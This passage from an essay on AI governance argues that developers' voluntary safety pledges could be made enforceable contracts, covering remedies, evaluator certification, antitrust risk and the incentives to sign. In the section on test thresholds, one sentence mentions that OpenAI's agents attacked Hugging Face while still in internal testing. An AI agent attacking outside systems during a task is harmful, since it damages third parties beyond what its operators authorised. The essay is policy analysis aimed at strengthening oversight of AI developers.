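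Shareholders might object that the directors had given away the company's money. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day of signing, which is low because a windfall is unlikely. They add that in Delaware shareholders would normally have only three years from the signing to sue. Directors who sign a safety pledge before they know whether it will delay a valuable product could use both arguments.

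Finding an adequate remedy is a bigger problem. *England & Wales & Windfalls*, an analysis of the proposal under English law, warns that damages would probably not compensate the distributor properly and that other remedies would often be unavailable, so the agreement could be unenforceable in practice. The problem is worse for a safety pledge, because if a developer promises a nonprofit that it will run a test and then doesn't, the nonprofit loses no money.

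### Rewriting a vague pledge

Suppose a developer published the sentence "We aim to subject our most capable models to rigorous independent testing before release." A court would be very unlikely to enforce it as a contract, but seven changes would give it a much better chance.

The developer must make its promise to someone, so the new version begins "The Company agrees with the Foundation". The Foundation is an independent nonprofit, and in return it agrees to recruit evaluators, protect the developer's secrets and let the developer advertise the arrangement. These terms establish who accepted the promise and what the developer received for it. The Foundation also needs money to sue. Requiring the developer to pay the Foundation's legal fees if the Foundation wins is risky in California, because the law would then let the developer recover its own fees if the developer won. It would be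 safer for the developer to pay into a legal fund at the start.

Because people could argue about which models are the "most capable," the contract instead requires a test before customers get access to any model with a new version number, and at least every six months. A threshold based on computing power would be harder to manipulate, but Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that many earlier thresholds missed the first reasoning models, which were plainly at the frontier. To cover models that a developer is still testing internally, as OpenAI was when its agents attacked Hugging Face, the contract would also have to require tests before internal use.

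An enforceable pledge would replace vague terms such as "aim to" and "rigorous" with a required act. For example, the company "shall give the evaluator access to the finished model for 20 working days to run the tests in Schedule A". A judge can use dates and access logs to check whether the company complied. But the developer has promised only to allow the tests, and could release the model after a disastrous result. A stricter version would forbid release if the evaluator found that the model had crossed a threshold listed in the schedule.

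Someone has to decide whether the tests took place and what they showed. The contract lets the Foundation choose the evaluator and makes the evaluator's certificate final unless it was given dishonestly. Courts usually respect similar clauses in building contracts, where an architect certifies the builder's work. This clause could spare the judge an inquiry as long as Robart's, but it works only if the evaluator is independent. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties and observe a waiting period before moving between auditing and the industry.

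The fifth change limits amendments. The developer must give 180 days' notice, and no amendment applies to a model whose training has already begun, so the developer couldn't drop an inconvenient promise just before it applied. Without a fixed term or notice period, the developer would probably have more freedom. In *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), the California Supreme Court let a company end an open-ended job-security policy after a reasonable time and with reasonable notice.

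The test schedule should also be a dated copy attached to the contract, because a term that refers to something outside the contract can change in meaning later. OpenAI believed its defence contract would hold the government to current standards even if the law changed. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (2026) argues that courts would read "lawful purposes" to mean whatever is lawful when a dispute arises, so OpenAI may not have the protection it expected.

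The contract should name who may sue, in this example the Foundation and any customer that pays the developer more than $100,000 a year. Naming them removes most of the doubt about whether the parties meant to benefit them, and the spending minimum spares the developer from millions of potential plaintiffs. Because the Foundation might become too friendly with the developer, the contract could also let a second nonprofit sue if the Foundation does nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest a similar safeguard for their distributor, which they take from legal scholar Geoffrey Manne's proposal that charities appoint outside "contract plaintiffs" to monitor their managers and take them to court.

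Finally, the parties agree on two remedies. The developer pays $50 million for each release that breaks the contract, and the Foundation can ask a judge to suspend the release until the tests are finished. Agreeing on the sum in advance means the Foundation doesn't have to prove a loss. American courts won't enforce a sum that is really a punishment, so the parties should record how they estimated the amount, for example from the cost of studying an untested model after its release. A judge doesn't have to follow the suspension clause, but Delaware's courts often give such clauses considerable weight.

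### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, outside experts who work within a developer. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. These promises are well suited to a contract because the developer can give the evaluator access in exchange for confidentiality.

Developers already sign contracts with outside testers, but Brundage and colleagues found that the public rarely sees the terms and that developers can heavily influence what gets tested and published. A tester who depends on the developer for access may also be reluctant to sue. The developer could address the secrecy by publishing the main terms, and the reluctance to sue by letting the Foundation enforce them.

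The contract should list what the evaluators may see. Brundage and colleagues mention the inner workings of models, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. The contract should also let the evaluators tell the board, and after a fixed period the public, if the developer refuses them access. A judge could order the developer to restore a login or hand over a record much more easily than to be safe. The parties should not promise too much, though, because Brundage and colleagues think the top two of their four levels of assurance are not yet feasible, including the one at which auditors could rule out serious deception by the company.

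### Can rivals bind one another?

A developer might sign an enforceable pledge only if its competitors did too. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* describes this problem as a prisoner's dilemma. Every company may be better off if all of them are careful, but one that cuts corners can get ahead. A contract in which each developer promised the others to delay dangerous models would address this directly.

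But antitrust law may prohibit such an agreement even if the companies' motives are good. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding. The society argued that low bids led to unsafe buildings, but the court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. Some developers already face a suit over an alleged agreement to slow down.

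Each developer can reduce the antitrust risk by signing its own contract with the Foundation, on terms that don't depend on what the others do. An agreement to allow testing is also easier to defend than an agreement to delay. O'Keefe and colleagues note that the FTC has accepted that companies can cooperate on social responsibility without harming competition. Ball warns that even sharing safety information directly could create antitrust problems, and recommends an intermediary. The Foundation could fill that role if it didn't pass on release dates or other commercial plans. The companies could also ask the Justice Department whether it would object to the arrangement, as the IEEE did before it changed its patent policy in 2015. A favourable answer would not prevent private suits.

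These precautions only partly solve the prisoner's dilemma. A developer that signs alone is still the only one disadvantaged by delay, and a clause that takes effect only once its rivals have signed looks more like an agreement among the developers. Congress could solve this by exempting specified safety agreements from antitrust law.

### Would a developer sign?

A developer gains from a pledge if

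R − C − p × L > 0,

where R is the value of the trust it earns, C the cost of keeping the pledge, p the probability that a court finds a breach, and L what the developer would then have to pay. But the developer will also compare the result with what it would gain from a vague pledge. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it has these choices:

| Pledge | R | C | p × L | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
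| Vague statement on a website | $30 million | $5 million | $0 | $25 million |
| Contract with no limit on damages | $60 million | $25 million | 10% × $200 million = $20 million | $15 million |
| Contract with an agreed sum | $60 million | $25 million | 10% × $50 million = $5 million | $30 million |

The developer would benefit from signing the contract without a limit, but it would still choose the vague statement. The agreed sum reduces the risk enough that the developer would choose the contract instead. But if releasing a model two months early would earn the developer $100 million, it could break the contract, pay the $50 million and still be $50 million better off. The agreed sum would then fail to deter a breach when competition was strongest, so the Foundation's right to ask a judge to suspend the release matters more than the money.

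The result also depends on how much people trust vague pledges. Wildeford cites Google, which promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons and removed the promise in early 2025. If enough companies did this and the value of a vague pledge fell to $10 million, the developer would gain only $5 million from it, so even the contract without a limit would be better.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses a mathematical model of competing AI companies and finds that they would benefit from joining a Windfall Clause in many scenarios, and would join more often when the competition was more dangerous. But no frontier developer appears to have signed one since O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the clause in 2020. They warned that time was short, because the clause becomes more expensive for a company as its chance of enormous profits grows.

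Patent owners have a more immediate reason to sign, since a place in a popular standard brings them licensing fees from a whole industry. Governments could give developers a similar reason by buying models only from those that accept outside audits, as Brundage and colleagues recommend. Ball proposes a larger reward, protecting developers from liability for customers' misuse of their models if they voluntarily submit to a government-approved private overseer.

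That might persuade many developers to sign, but it would leave victims worse off. For example, a patient injured when criminals used a model to attack her hospital could lose her negligence claim against the developer. The exchange would be worthwhile only if the overseer prevented more harm than the threat of such lawsuits does, and nobody has good evidence yet on whether it would.

### Does liability make companies promise less?

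Climate pledges offer the best evidence that legal risk can make companies say less about their commitments. In June 2024 Canada began requiring companies to support many environmental claims using recognised methods or face penalties of up to 3% of worldwide revenue. The Pathways Alliance, a group of oil sands companies, promptly removed nearly everything from its website and blamed uncertainty about the law. In its November 2025 budget, the Canadian government proposed repealing parts of the law, partly because it thought some companies had slowed or reversed their environmental work in response.

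Some companies keep their climate goals but stop talking about them, which critics call greenhushing. The climate consultancy South Pole surveyed more than 1,200 companies in 2022 and found that nearly a quarter of those with science-based emissions targets did not plan to publicise them. The survey doesn't show how many of them kept quiet because they feared lawsuits, and South Pole sells advice to such companies.

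Research is mixed on whether the threat of lawsuits makes companies tell investors more or less. Jonathan Rogers and Andrew Van Buskirk found in 2009 that companies gave investors less information after shareholders had sued them over their disclosures. In 2019 Joel Houston and colleagues studied court rulings that made such suits easier or harder to bring, and found that companies at greater risk of being sued issued more earnings forecasts. One explanation is that they wanted to warn investors of bad news before anyone could accuse them of hiding it. The threat of liability may therefore lead companies to make fewer promises but issue more warnings, such as those in Anthropic's prospectus.

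Fewer promises could still be an improvement, because one enforceable promise to allow testing may be more useful to a hospital choosing a model than ten statements about aiming for safety. The hospital can't easily tell whether a developer means its pledge when any developer can publish the same sentence without risking anything. A developer that risks $50 million and a suspended release if it breaks its pledge gives the hospital better evidence of its intentions.

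Vaguer promises are still useful, however. Wildeford argues that voluntary commitments let companies try out safety practices before governments make them compulsory. A developer is unlikely to announce experimental tests if it must pay $50 million for abandoning one that doesn't work. The developer could put the few tests it is confident about in the contract with the Foundation and keep the experimental ones in its safety framework, as long as it tells customers which document is binding.
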